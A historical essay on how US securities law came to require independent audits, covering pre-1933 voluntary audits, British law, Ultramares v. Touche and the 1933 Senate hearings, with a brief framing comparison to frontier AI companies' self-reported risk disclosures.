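# Why US Securities Law Came to Require Independent Audits, and Whether Frontier AI Disclosure Will Follow

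## What an audit is, and why companies bought audits before 1933

US securities law works mainly by disclosure. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 leave investors to decide which shares are worth buying. The acts require an issuer, meaning a company that sells securities to the public or has them traded, to publish its finances. The law also requires the issuer to hire an outside accountant to examine the figures and sign a conclusion about them. Congress could have required only that companies publish their finances, and punished those that lied. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies publish their own accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks.

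Lenders and investors wanted an outside check on companies' accounts long before the 1933 disclosure law required one, and most public companies were already paying for audits. These voluntary audits had real value, but a reader of an auditor's certificate had little idea how much checking the auditor had done. After a 1931 court decision, the reader also usually had no claim against an auditor who had merely been careless.

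### One balance sheet

A hypothetical furniture maker's year-end balance sheet lists $20,000 in the bank, $50,000 that customers owe, and $30,000 of timber and unsold chairs, for total assets of $100,000. The company owes $60,000 to its bank and suppliers, so its net worth is $40,000. When the company gives this balance sheet to a lender, it is making a disclosure. If nobody outside the company has examined the figures, that disclosure is self-reporting.

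In an audit, an auditor asks the bank to confirm the cash, inspects the chairs and writes to the customers. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the balance sheet gives a true picture. This opinion is an attestation, which the securities acts call certification. The balance sheet remains the company's statement. Suppose the bookkeeper has invented $45,000 of the money customers owe. The company then has $55,000 of assets against $60,000 of debts, so it is insolvent. A lender couldn't tell this from reading the balance sheet, but a few letters to customers would expose it.

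Two sets of rules apply to this page. Accounting principles govern what it should say, such as whether a chair that cost $10 to make and now sells for $7 is recorded at $10 or $7. Auditing standards govern how it is checked, such as whether the auditor must write to the customers or may rely on the ledger. A page can follow accounting principles perfectly and still include money owed by customers who do not exist. People in the 1930s often blurred the distinction between accounting and auditing. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, a study of what Congress expected of auditors, notes that even William O. Douglas, a law professor who wrote on the 1933 act and later ran the federal securities regulator, used "accountant" and "auditor" interchangeably.

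The last term, independence, means having no financial or personal ties to the company that could bias the auditor's judgement. An auditor who owns a tenth of the furniture maker has an obvious reason to overlook the missing customers. Because the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who wants the job again next year also has a reason, though a less obvious one. This client-pays model was normal in the 1920s and still is.

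### What a sound company gains from an audit

A second set of invented numbers shows why a company with honest books would pay for this without any law. Imagine 100 issuers, each offering one share. Eighty of the shares are worth $100. The other 20 are worth $40, because the companies behind them have false accounts. Buyers know the proportions but cannot tell which company is which, so they pay the average for every share:

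(80 × $100 + 20 × $40) ÷ 100 = $88

Each sound company loses $12 on its share and each bad one gains $48.

Now let all 100 companies seek an audit from an auditor who catches half of the bad ones. Ten bad companies fail and sell at $40. Ninety companies get a certificate, and buyers pay the average value of those 90:

(80 × $100 + 10 × $40) ÷ 90 = about $93.33

A sound company is $5.33 better off than before, and it will gladly pay any fee below that.

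Bad companies apply for audits too. If a company refuses an audit when every other company accepts one, buyers will assume it is bad and offer only $40. Applying gives a bad company an even chance of $93.33 or $40, an average of $66.67. Even bad companies therefore have a reason to apply without a statute requiring them to.

How much the certificate is worth depends on how many bad companies the auditor catches.

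| Share of bad companies caught | Bad companies still certified | Price of a certified share | Gain to a sound company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $88.00 | $0.00 |
| 10% | 18 | $88.98 | $0.98 |
| 50% | 10 | $93.33 | $5.33 |
| 90% | 2 | $98.54 | $10.54 |
| All | 0 | $100.00 | $12.00 |

An auditor has to find a false account and then report it. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo included both steps in a definition of audit quality that researchers still use. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes it as the joint probability that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An auditor who finds 16 of the 20 bad companies but keeps quiet about six of them produces the same $93.33 as one who finds only ten and reports them all. Finding a breach takes competence and reporting it takes independence, and even a perfectly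 skilled auditor who never reports anything is worth nothing to a buyer.

In this simple version, the 100 shares fetch $8,800 in total with or without the audit, which only changes how that money is divided. But suppose the owners of sound companies refuse to sell for less than $90. Without the audit, the price is $88, so they keep their shares and only the $40 ones remain on offer. With the audit, the price is $93.33 and they sell, so sound companies need the audit to raise money from strangers.

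### Whether companies would buy enough auditing without a law

*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the two main reasons economists give for requiring audits even if sound companies gain from buying them voluntarily.

The first argument is that auditing is a public good. A careful audit of one company makes people slightly more willing to trust the whole market, but the company that pays for it gains only the part of the benefit that shows up in its own share price. It therefore buys less auditing than investors as a group would want. The second argument is that an audit may be a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Investors see the certificate but not whether the auditor wrote to the customers. If an auditor who catches half of the bad companies and one who catches a tenth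 sign the same words, buyers will pay the same for both signatures, so a company has good reason to hire the cheaper firm. As more companies do so, the value of a certificate falls from $5.33 towards $0.98. Bourveau and colleagues add lesser arguments, including the savings from a standard form of audit and the stiffer penalties that a state can impose.

The best-known reply comes from Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*. They start from the separation of ownership and control. Managers run a company with other people's money, and the owners expect some of it to be misused. Owners therefore pay less for shares, which costs the managers money and gives them their own reason to hire a monitor. According to *Auditing*, a historical survey by Maltby and Chandler, the two economists traced audits from the English merchant guilds through joint-stock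 companies to limited companies, and concluded that audits generally preceded the legislation.

That explains why managers would want an auditor, but not why the auditor would stand up to them. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave a reason. An auditor's name is valuable only while people trust it, and all its clients pay for that name. Suppose an audit firm has 50 clients who each pay $1,000 a year. If it covers up for one client to keep that $1,000, it risks the other $49,000. A firm with two such clients risks only $1,000. On this reasoning, large firms with many clients should be less likely to give in to management, even though management pays them.

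The accounting scholar Peter Armstrong, whose objection Maltby and Chandler report, identified a weakness in this account, which is that "monitors are agents too". If owners need an auditor because managers look after themselves, they need someone to watch the auditor for the same reason, and so on without end. Armstrong also doubted that reputation tracks conduct closely, since an auditor can keep a good name while doing poor work. Bad audits hurt an auditor's reputation only if they are discovered. A false account that an auditor misses may surface only when the company fails, and many never surface, so the $49,000 in the example is at risk only some of the time.

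A law would not necessarily work better than a market that works badly. Bourveau and colleagues list the usual worries: regulators know less about a company than its investors do, they tend to write one rule for everybody, and a well-organised profession may lobby for rules that mainly bring it customers. Companies in an unregulated market can also buy too much auditing. If the audit in the example cost $6 a share, a sound company would end up with $87.33, less than the $88 it got when nobody had an audit, but it would still buy the audit because refusing would leave it with $40.

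About four in five US public companies had an auditor by 1933 without any general federal mandate, which fits Watts and Zimmerman's argument well. The record is much less reassuring about the quality of those audits.

### British law and the professional auditor

Britain had tried both compulsory and voluntary audits by the time Americans took up the question of whether to require them. Parliament made audits compulsory for joint-stock companies in 1844, made them voluntary in 1856, soon after limited liability arrived, and made them compulsory again in 1900. It did not require auditors to hold a professional qualification until 1947.

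The first company auditors were often shareholders. An 1845 act offered model clauses that required each of a company's two auditors to own at least one share, on the theory that an owner would examine the books carefully. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) describes witnesses who took a different view before a parliamentary committee on railway accounts in 1849. The accountant William Quilter argued that a man acts more independently when he has no money at stake. Sir John Easthope, a former railway chairman, said that if the auditor depended on the directors it would be "better to have no audit at all; it would be delusive".

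Professional accountants gradually took over the work. Their professional bodies received royal charters in Scotland in the mid-1850s and in England and Wales in 1880, and the title "chartered accountant" came to distinguish better practitioners. By 1886 professionals audited 77 per cent (725 of 943) of the companies on UK stock exchanges whose auditors historians can identify. No general law required companies to hire professionals, so this is some of the strongest historical evidence for the market explanation.

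Edwards and West found 69 British companies that used a "continuous audit", in which accountants checked the books throughout the year, in the second half of the nineteenth century. They think these were a fraction of the total. Companies presented the continuous audit as an independent check for shareholders, but directors used it largely to monitor their own clerks and, at times, to get advice on running the business. Some of the voluntary demand for auditors therefore came from managers who wanted help, so buying an audit was weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than it seemed.

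British opinion also differed from later American law, which required companies both to disclose their accounts and to have them audited. Maltby and Chandler describe a study of the witnesses who gave evidence on company law between the 1830s and the 1890s. On the whole, these witnesses preferred compulsory audits to compulsory publication of accounts, because publication would give information to competitors. They saw the audit as a substitute for disclosure, since an auditor could inspect the books in private and tell the shareholders that all was well.

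### State laws and the bankers' bulletins

The American profession grew up under strong British influence. Price Waterhouse, which began in London, did 23 per cent of the audits that Bourveau and colleagues counted for 1927, the largest share of any firm. Robert Montgomery's *Auditing Theory and Practice*, the leading American textbook, first appeared in 1912. The country had no general rule about who needed an audit or what one should involve.

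State law did not fill this gap. Kansas passed the first modern securities statute in 1911, and other states followed with "blue sky" laws, named after promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the sky. Many of these laws let a state official forbid the sale of securities that seemed unfair, rather than making the seller publish the facts and letting the buyer decide. New York instead passed an anti-fraud statute, the Martin Act, in 1921. States enforced their laws weakly, and a promoter could avoid a strict law by selling from another state. In 1930 a national conference of state commissioners proposed a uniform act to address such problems, but only five states adopted it, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Timeline*.

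Bankers did more for auditing than the states did. A bank that lent to a manufacturer relied on the manufacturer's balance sheet, and the new Federal Reserve Banks might in turn have to lend to that bank against the manufacturer's note. The Federal Trade Commission had noticed in its investigations that calling a statement "verified" could mean almost anything. It asked the American Institute of Accountants, a national professional body, for a memorandum on audit methods, and the Federal Reserve Board sent the result to bankers as *Approved Methods for the Preparation of Balance Sheet Statements* (1917).

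Much of the bulletin's advice is sensible and specific. The auditor should examine cash, notes and investments on the same day, so that a treasurer cannot hide a shortage in one by borrowing from another. The bulletin makes 27 numbered suggestions on inventories alone, including comparing this year's gross profit with last year's to see whether the stock figure makes sense. But it also reports that probably more than 90 per cent of the statements that public accountants certified rested on an examination of the books, without any supervision of the stock count or independent appraisal of the assets. For customers' debts, the item that sank the furniture maker, the bulletin calls confirmation from the customer the best possible check, but lists it under "Optional" and advises it "if time permits and the client does not object". A client that had invented its customers could presumably avoid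 the check by objecting.

Twelve years later the Institute revised the text, and the Federal Reserve Board issued it as *Verification of Financial Statements* (1929). The revision dropped the word "Optional" from the advice on confirming customers' debts, but still treated confirmation as the best practice rather than a requirement. Where a company had a good system of internal check, in which clerks' work was arranged so that one caught another's errors, the auditor could test only a sample of transactions. The auditor also decided how much work each case needed. The bulletin warned that the procedure "will not necessarily disclose defalcations" (embezzlement), and it offered a model certificate in which the auditor certified that the statements "in my opinion" set forth the company's financial condition.

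Both bulletins were recommendations, and neither was written chiefly for investors. Samuel Broad, an accountant who presented a later revision, said in the *Statement of Samuel J. Broad* that the 1929 text dealt primarily with examinations for credit purposes. A banker could ask the borrower a follow-up question, demand a fuller audit, or decline the loan, but someone buying ten shares through a broker could only decline to buy.

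### Ripley, the crash and the stock exchange

William Z. Ripley, a Harvard economist, brought shareholders' complaints to a wide public by attacking corporate secrecy in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1926 and in his book *Main Street and Wall Street* in 1927. He objected that companies with thousands of small owners told them almost nothing about how the business was doing, and he wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers to make companies report. He was arguing more for disclosure than for audits, but audits depend on disclosure because an auditor attests only to what the company chooses to publish. If the balance sheet has six lines and no sales figure, shareholders cannot learn the company's sales from even a flawless audit.

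Such complaints had little force while prices were rising. The market crashed in October 1929, and by the middle of 1932 shares on the New York Stock Exchange had lost 83 per cent of their pre-crash value, according to the SEC Historical Society. The losses left many people asking what they had bought. A fall of that size does not by itself show that anyone's accounts were false, since honest companies lost value too.

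Ivar Kreuger, a Swedish financier, built a worldwide match business by lending money to governments in return for monopolies, and raised much of that money by selling securities to Americans. He died in Paris in March 1932, his empire collapsed that spring, and investigators soon found that many of the assets on the books did not exist. Bourveau and colleagues describe his main company, Kreuger & Toll, as a pyramid scheme that had resisted audits. They cite the accounting historians Flesher and Flesher for the view that its bankruptcy did a good deal to bring about the securities acts. Investors should have taken the resistance to audits as a warning, but high dividends and Kreuger's fame reassured them. This is a real difficulty for the theory that investors' suspicion alone will make bad companies accept audits.

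From April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange asked every company that applied to list its securities to agree that independent public accountants would audit its future annual statements, beginning with those published more than three months after the agreement. A certificate setting out the scope of the audit and any reservations would accompany the statements. Wiesen quotes these terms from a later account by W. A. Staub, a leading accountant. The exchange's president announced the policy on 6 January 1933. Companies had offered many reasons why they should be exempt, but the exchange had made exceptions only for certain railways, whose books federal inspectors could already examine.

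Staub called the announcement the culmination of some years of informal pressure, and traced it to J. M. B. Hoxsey, an official who had been urging listed companies to improve their accounts since the 1920s. The Kreuger scandal may well have made the request harder to refuse, but beyond the timing, the evidence that it caused the rule is thin.

A private rule of this kind addresses part of the public-good problem, because an exchange gains from trust in all of its listings and can require audits that a single company might skip. But the rule applied only to companies making new applications, did not cover securities that traded elsewhere, and did not settle how thorough an audit should be.

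### *Ultramares v. Touche*

It also left open what happened to a person who relied on a bad certificate. New York's highest court had recently answered that question. Bourveau and colleagues place the case in 1932, but the opinion is dated 6 January 1931.

Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber and relied on borrowed money. Early in 1924 it had the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. audit its balance sheet for the end of 1923, as it had in each of the three years before. The auditors knew that Stern would show the result to banks and other lenders, and supplied 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. It reported a net worth of $1,070,715.26, but the company was insolvent.

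The biggest falsehood was a crude addition to the ledger. On a Sunday in February, a junior accountant from the audit firm finished bringing the ledger up to date and calculated that customers owed $644,758.17. The Stern employee in charge of the accounts then added another $706,843.07 of sales underneath in his own handwriting, all fictitious. The junior saw the new figure and included it in the total, supposing that someone would verify it later. A jury could find that nobody did. The journal contained no such sales, and the seventeen invoices supporting them lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers. The auditors had other warnings, having already found $303,863.20 of errors in an inventory of $347,219.08 and learned that Stern had pledged the same customers' debts to as many as four banks at once.

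In March 1924 Stern asked Ultramares Corporation for loans. Ultramares was a factor, a firm that finances trade, and it insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet first. It received one of the 32 copies and began to lend. Stern went bankrupt the following January. Ultramares sued the auditors, and a jury awarded it $187,576.32 for negligence.

The Court of Appeals overturned the award. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) accepted that the evidence supported a finding of careless work. The court had to decide whether the auditors owed a duty of care to a lender that had not hired them and whose name they had never heard. If they did, Cardozo wrote, a slip or an overlooked forgery might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

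Ultramares relied heavily on an earlier ruling by the same court, *Glanzer v. Shepard*. In that case, a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy, and the court held the weighers liable to the buyer when the weight was wrong. Cardozo distinguished the two cases by whom the work was for. The weighers knew the buyer, the cargo and the sum at stake, and the purpose of their certificate was to inform the buyer. Touche, Niven had done its work primarily for Stern, which might show it to anyone, in any number of deals of any size. Cardozo also worried that the principle would make a lawyer who gave an opinion on a city's bonds liable to everyone who bought them. He doubted, too, that a businessman who receives a certificate without paying for it expects protection from anything beyond fraud.

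Auditors were still liable to outsiders for fraud, which Cardozo interpreted broadly enough to include certifying as fact something the auditor did not know to be true. Touche, Niven had certified that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and a jury could find that nobody had checked. The firm answered that it had followed the usual practice of testing a sample, about 200 invoices in all. Cardozo reasoned that sampling may show whether ordinary entries are sound, but it cannot show whether a suspicious late addition has any support unless the sample includes that addition. Gross carelessness could therefore be evidence of fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim.

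For ordinary carelessness, an auditor was liable only to the client, under their contract. But in a case like Stern's, the client's own managers had forged the books, and the auditor's failure to notice hardly hurt them. The people it did hurt could recover their losses only by proving something close to dishonesty. In the pricing example, a buyer who pays $93.33 for a certified share worth $40 loses $53.33, and the auditor whose mistake caused the loss owes that buyer nothing. Auditors' main reason to be careful on investors' behalf was therefore their own reputation.

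Whether Cardozo drew the line in the right place is still arguable. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Company* (1992), the Supreme Court of California noted that courts and commentators had debated the issue ever since. The fear of ruinous claims was reasonable, because Touche, Niven could not set its fee to cover loans it did not know about. Yet the firm had handed over 32 certified copies knowing what they were for. Cardozo left open whether wider liability would be wrong, but he thought judges should not create it, writing, "A change so revolutionary, if expedient, must be wrought by legislation."

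Accountants won the main point in the case but still took it as a warning. Bourveau and colleagues describe how it exposed a gap between what investors thought auditors were promising in a certificate and the work auditors had actually done. They write that leading firms then pushed to promise less, by giving an opinion on whether a company had followed accepted accounting practice instead of certifying its financial position. The exchange began asking companies for auditors' certificates while auditors were trying to make this change.

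## How Congress chose private auditors over government ones in 1933

Cardozo had left it to legislators to decide whether auditors should owe more to investors. Just over two years later, Congress was writing a securities law and had to decide whether anyone outside a company should check the figures it published. Government auditors would not have depended on company fees. A Senate committee heard from one representative of the accountants and favoured private auditors, whom the companies would choose and pay.

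### From S. 875 to the Securities Act

Members of Congress had been trying to regulate the sale of securities since 1919, when Representative Taylor of Colorado introduced a bill modelled on the British Companies Act. It died in committee, and a 1922 bill against fraud by mail never passed the Senate. Wiesen quotes Huston Thompson, who helped draft a new bill in 1933, telling senators that the bill's registration requirements came from Taylor's bill and from the state commissioners' uniform act.

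The new bill was S. 875 in the Senate and H.R. 4314 in the House. The Senate Banking and Currency Committee heard witnesses from 31 March to 8 April 1933 and published the testimony as *Securities act, hearings, 73d Congress, 1st session, on S. 875* (1933). The bill was only about 30 pages long because it left the details to the Federal Trade Commission. It required an officer of each issuer to swear that the issuer's statements were correct, and it allowed the Commission to revoke the registration of an issuer that had filed false information.

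Accounts differ on what audits the bill originally required. Wiesen writes that it required government auditors to examine issuers until Colonel Arthur Carter, the accountants' witness, persuaded the committee to drop the requirement. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*, the drafters at first gave little thought to independent audits and called for an audit only where a company's filing looked doubtful.

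The testimony fits the Historical Society's version better. Carter told the committee that he could not see how the Commission could do its duty "by merely accepting a statement" that no independent accountant had examined. He is unlikely to have raised this objection if the bill had sent government auditors to every issuer. Carter and Ferdinand Pecora, the committee's counsel, also discussed how closely the Commission should re-examine a filing before cancelling a registration, which suggests that the Commission would conduct a full examination only when something seemed wrong.

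Senator Reynolds spoke of a government audit "as suggested by Senator Barkley" and thought registration fees would pay for it. The committee may therefore have debated and rejected a corps of federal auditors that the bill had never proposed.

The text that became law had a separate origin. On a Thursday in early April, the Harvard law professor Felix Frankfurter asked his colleague James Landis to help with a new draft. They took the night train to Washington, where Landis worked with two other lawyers, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran. Landis later recalled that they had a bill "in reasonable shape" by late Saturday night. They had started from the British Companies Act. Britain had required company audits since 1900, so the statute could have included an audit clause even without Carter's testimony.

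The Senate committee continued with its own bill, and its chairman, Fletcher, submitted a seven-page report on 27 April, *Regulation of securities, report to accompany S. 875* (1933). The act became law on 27 May. Its text in the U.S. Statutes at Large assigned administration to the Federal Trade Commission, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took over the following year. Carter clearly influenced the senators, but the usual account, that his testimony put the independent audit into the act, overstates his role.

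### Colonel Carter's arguments

Carter was the managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants. The SEC Historical Society believes he was the only representative of the organised accounting profession to testify before the Senate committee. He asked it to require every issuer to provide an independent accountant's certificate. He argued that the bill as it stood would leave the Commission to find out what was wrong with a filing, when the issuer should be responsible for providing reliable information in the first place.

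Carter said that 85 per cent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. Senator Gore concluded that an audit requirement would add no expense, and Carter replied, "Not to them." When the committee's chairman pointed out that the bill also covered companies not on the exchange, Carter answered that those were the ones that should have independent audits.

The figure is consistent with the audit rates Bourveau and colleagues found. It showed that large companies could tolerate an audit requirement. But the requirement would most affect smaller companies outside the exchange, and Carter gave no figure for those.

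Gore also asked whether there were enough accountants to do the work. Carter said that about 15,000 certified public accountants had qualified under state laws, of whom 2,000 belonged to his society. But the states had very different standards, so the total was less informative than it seemed. Ollie Butler, a Commerce Department lawyer who had helped to draft the bill, told the same committee that some states' licensing statutes were adequate and others "not so adequate".

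Carter's main argument against government auditors was that private ones already knew the companies. An accountant who had worked for an issuer for 20 years would know its business and the weak points in its books, and could examine it faster and more cheaply than a government auditor new to the company. This is plausible, but such an accountant would also have an interest in keeping the client's fees, which the senators did not discuss.

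Reynolds asked what would happen if the government hired 500 or 600 auditors from Carter's own organisation, at least a quarter of its members. Carter doubted that men in public practice would leave it for government work, but conceded that they might if the pay were good enough. He added that Washington would need more buildings to house them. Reynolds replied, "Then we had better not pass this bill at all," though Wiesen cannot tell whether he was joking.

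Carter said private auditors charged an average of $25 a day, from $15 for a junior to $100 for a partner. A small car dealer's audit might take two and a half days, which would cost $250 if a partner did all of it. He said the average company paid between $500 and $700 a year.

Nobody used these figures to test the case against federal auditors. At $25 a day, a $600 audit takes 24 days. If 600 government auditors had worked equally fast for 250 days a year, they could have done 6,250 such audits. At the same daily rate, that would have cost $3.75 million, or $600 an audit. So if the government had paid the going rate, private auditors would have been cheaper only because they already knew the client, an advantage they would not have had with a company that had never been audited.

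In the best-known exchange of the hearing, Senator Barkley asked Carter whether his organisation was related to that of the company controllers, the employees who run a company's accounts. Both groups had 2,000 members, and the controllers' representatives had appeared before the committee the day before. Carter said the groups were unrelated and that his members audited the controllers. When Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience."

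Barkley wondered whether a controller was much the same as an auditor, since controllers also had to know about auditing. Carter agreed that a controller had the knowledge, but said he "is not independent." A controller worked for the company and took orders from his superiors. The accountants Carter represented were paid by their clients but did not take orders from them.

### Accounts as opinion

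Carter also objected to the clause that made an officer swear to the accounts. He did not see how anyone could swear that a balance sheet with many millions of dollars of assets was correct as a matter of fact. He said an independent accountant could give only an opinion: "That is all anyone can give as to a balance sheet." He warned that investors too readily took such figures as indisputable, and would rely on them even more if the government were involved.

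George O. May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, explained the same idea more fully in *Memorandum Regarding Securities Bill—H R 4314* (May, 1933). He argued that a modern business's accounts rest on conventions, assumptions and judgement as well as facts. To work out a year's profit, a company must estimate how long its machinery will last and how much its unsold goods will sell for. A new invention could make the machinery worthless the next year, and a change in fashion could make the goods worthless too.

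When Congress took up the 1934 act, May (1934) used the film business as an example in *National securities exchange bill, Senate 2693*. May explained that studios had once set all of a film's rentals against its cost until they had covered the cost, and counted everything after that as profit. Later they found that rentals usually followed a curve, starting high and falling to nothing after perhaps two years, and they spread the cost along the same curve.

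Suppose a film costs $100,000 and earns $80,000 in rentals in its first year and $40,000 in its second. Under the older method, the studio reports no profit in the first year and $20,000 in the second. Under the newer one, it charges two-thirds of the cost to the first year, because two-thirds of the rentals arrive then, and reports profits of about $13,333 and $6,667. Both sets of accounts are honest, but someone deciding whether to buy shares after the first year would see a profit of $13,333 in one set and no profit in the other.

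An auditor cannot certify either figure as the true one. May therefore wanted each issuer to describe its accounting methods and provide three years of income statements. Someone competent would then declare that the company had applied its methods fairly and consistently. Readers could hold the company to those methods, and the check would catch a studio that switched methods in a bad year.

Accountants had good reason to call a profit figure an opinion, since it depends partly on the choice of accounting method. They had much less reason to say the same of a bank balance or a customer's debt, because the choice of method does not affect whether either exists. Neither man dwelt on this limit to the argument. The frauds at Fred Stern & Co. and in Kreuger's companies involved assets that did not exist, and an auditor could have discovered that by looking for them.

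May also disagreed with Carter about who should sign. His draft clause asked for a declaration by the issuer's treasurer, one of its principal accounting officers, or an independent public accountant. The profession's leading spokesman would therefore have let a company's own officer do what Carter insisted only an outsider could do. The Investment Bankers Association had already put May's suggestions, almost word for word, into amendments that it sent to the committees.

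### How much the senators deliberated

Twenty-five years after the hearings, the SEC (1958) stated that the committee had considered "at some length" whether the benefits to investors justified the expense of an independent audit. In another release that year, which Wiesen quotes, the SEC said the committee had also considered whether using government accountants was advisable and feasible.

A. A. Sommer, an SEC commissioner in the 1970s, described something closer to a bargain. He said Congress gave up the idea of federal auditors only because of the profession's "earnest importunings" and its assurances that it could do a satisfactory job. A member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise auditors, repeated the "conscience" exchange in a 2007 speech, *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*. The board member presented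 the outcome as Congress accepting the profession's proposal.

By the 1970s, auditors had a practical stake in this history. If the profession had won its role by promising to do what government auditors would have done, the SEC could reasonably expect it to act partly as an arm of government, for example by reporting a client's lawbreaking to the authorities. Others argued against such a role, saying that Congress had turned down federal auditors because managers would confide only in private ones. A commission on auditors' responsibilities asked Wiesen, who taught business at New York University, to find out what Congress had intended.

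He found that Congress had intended very little. Carter's testimony on auditing had filled fewer than eight pages of large type when the chairman told him, "We would like to get through with this." Carter got about one more page before the committee moved him on to securities salesmen's commissions. Members asked him again about British law and the auditor's opinion after he had explained both.

Like the senators, Robert Healy, chief counsel of the agency that was about to administer the act, was unsure what auditors did. When the chairman asked him whether an auditor would look beyond a company's books to the value of its assets, Healy replied that he found it hard to answer "because I do not know what they do".

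This evidence does not support the SEC's claim of long deliberation. The senators did ask about the cost of audits and the use of government staff, as the releases state, but they spent only a few minutes on both. The record of the two securities acts fills eleven volumes, so Congress could go into detail on subjects that interested it.

There is more evidence for Sommer's bargain. Carter did tell the senators that his members could do the work better than government staff, and they took his advice. But he promised no particular procedures, told them that a subordinate usually did the detailed work, and insisted that the result was only an opinion. The senators asked for no commitment in return, and Carter could not have given one for the whole profession, which had two rival national bodies. *I ask the profession to stand still* (Doron, 2011) describes the profession's leaders in these years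 as aloof from the opinions of outsiders, which makes a deliberate pledge to the public even less likely.

Wiesen's picture of a hurried and poorly informed committee is the closest to the transcript, although it is a little hard on the senators, who asked the right questions but accepted very short answers. Barkley asked who audits the auditors, which is still a good question. Reynolds asked whether the Commission would have to audit the figures again after the accountants had finished, a sensible question about any system of private checking.

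His study also had an interested publisher, the accountants' national institute, and a finding that Congress had expected little of auditors suited the institute's members. But he also reports evidence of high expectations, particularly the liability that the 1933 act placed on accountants, and he quotes enough of the testimony for readers to judge it themselves. His weakest point is his assumption that the original bill required government audits. If it did not, Congress gave up less in 1933 than he or Sommer supposed.

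### Licensing and reports to shareholders

Federal auditors were the most drastic alternative to the system Congress adopted. Congress could also have left auditing in private hands while deciding who was fit to do it. The accountant John A. Cooper had proposed a national register of accountants as early as 1899. Edward Hurley, a chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, later made similar proposals, which the American Institute of Accountants opposed.

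Senator Couzens revived the idea in 1933. He said the Bureau of Internal Revenue already certified the people who practised before it, so the government could license auditors too. Butler worried that accountants who failed to get a licence would protest, but Couzens thought such protests unimportant. Butler then suggested that the committee discuss the matter in private. Butler had also told the senators that directors in Britain could safely rely on their auditors because the central government had "absolute control" over such experts. This was wrong, since the British government did not license accountants.

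Licensing came up again at the Senate hearings on the 1934 act, when Senator Kean asked Healy for his view. Healy said he would be very pleased if public accountants one day held licences, reported to stockholders instead of directors, and had "a dignified position of responsibility under Federal laws". Pecora objected that a licence would not add to an accountant's knowledge, any more than admission to the bar adds to a lawyer's, and the chairman said the committee already had enough to deal with.

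Pecora was right about knowledge, but a regulator can also revoke a licence. The risk of losing the right to practise would have given an accountant a reason, apart from reputation or lawsuits, to stand up to a client. State boards could in principle supply that threat, but with standards as uneven as Butler described, investors could not count on it.

Healy's other suggestion had a precedent in the accounting profession. In 1932 a committee of the American Institute of Accountants had recommended a new form of certificate in which auditors "would specifically report to the shareholders". May quoted the recommendation in his 1934 memorandum.

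Addressing the audit report to shareholders would have helped them somewhat, because the directors could not then have treated it as private advice. But the directors could still have chosen the auditor, agreed the fee and hired someone else the next year. Wiesen points out that federal auditors would have solved this problem, though he finds that the 1933 Senate hearings did not focus on auditors' independence. Congress wrote the client-pays model into federal law with hardly any debate.

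### What accountants gained and what they feared

The act gave accountants a guaranteed market, which the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* calls a "boon". Listed companies brought them only modest new business, since most were already paying for audits. Doron (2016) calls the audits "symbolic reform" in the subtitle of *The Securities Acts and public accounting*. But accountants also gained authority over their clients. During the 1920s, a company that disliked its auditor's objections could often ignore them after getting a lawyer to advise that its preferred presentation was legal. This became harder once federal law required the auditor's certificate. One accountant wrote that the profession had been a tool in the hands of business and would now become "a tool for the control of business enterprise itself".

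Most accountants were less cheerful. They feared lawsuits because the 1933 act made them liable to investors for misleading statements, and they had little help in working out what this meant for them. In *Accountants and the Securities Act* (October 1933), the lawyer Spencer Gordon observed that most articles about the act scarcely mentioned accountants, which he attributed to the technical nature of their difficulties. Landis tried to reassure the New York accountants that the government depended on them too, saying, "We need you as you need us."

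Accountants also feared that the government would start to write their rules. The 1934 bill would have let the regulator prescribe how companies calculated their profits, and May asked the Senate committee to remove that power. The Interstate Commerce Commission had been prescribing railway accounts for more than 25 years, he wrote, in manuals hundreds of pages long. Two railways could still report very different results from almost identical transactions, while the public assumed that their figures were comparable. He thought that uniform rules would produce "a uniformly low standard". He proposed letting companies choose their methods within broad principles, as long as they disclosed those methods and used them consistently. This would also have left accountants with much more say.

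May asked Congress to require less auditing than it had planned. The 1934 bill called for certified statements every quarter. He argued that a quarter's profit was too uncertain to certify, and that an audit would delay figures that were useful mainly because they were recent. Nearly all companies closed their books on 31 December, and he told the senators that the profession could not take on so much more work at that time of year.

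May also warned them about the expense. He said an annual audit of Standard Oil of New Jersey, with its several hundred companies, would cost at least $250,000. Wiesen contrasts this with Carter's $500 to $700 and suggests that each man chose the figure that suited his case, Carter to win the work for private auditors and May to limit it. That may well be so, but the two figures do not really conflict. If Standard Oil had 400 companies, $250,000 would come to $625 per company.

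## What the 1933 and 1934 acts demanded, and what they changed at first

The *Securities Act of 1933* (U.S. Congress, 1933) applied when a company sold new securities to the public, and it required an audit. The *Securities Exchange Act* (U.S. Congress, 1934) applied for as long as a company's securities traded on a national exchange, but it let the SEC decide whether companies' annual reports needed an audit.

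### Certified accounts in the registration statement

Under the 1933 act, a company could not use the mails or interstate commerce to sell a security until its registration statement took effect, normally 20 days after filing. Congress exempted sales within a single state and most railway securities, and it let the Commission exempt issues of up to $100,000.

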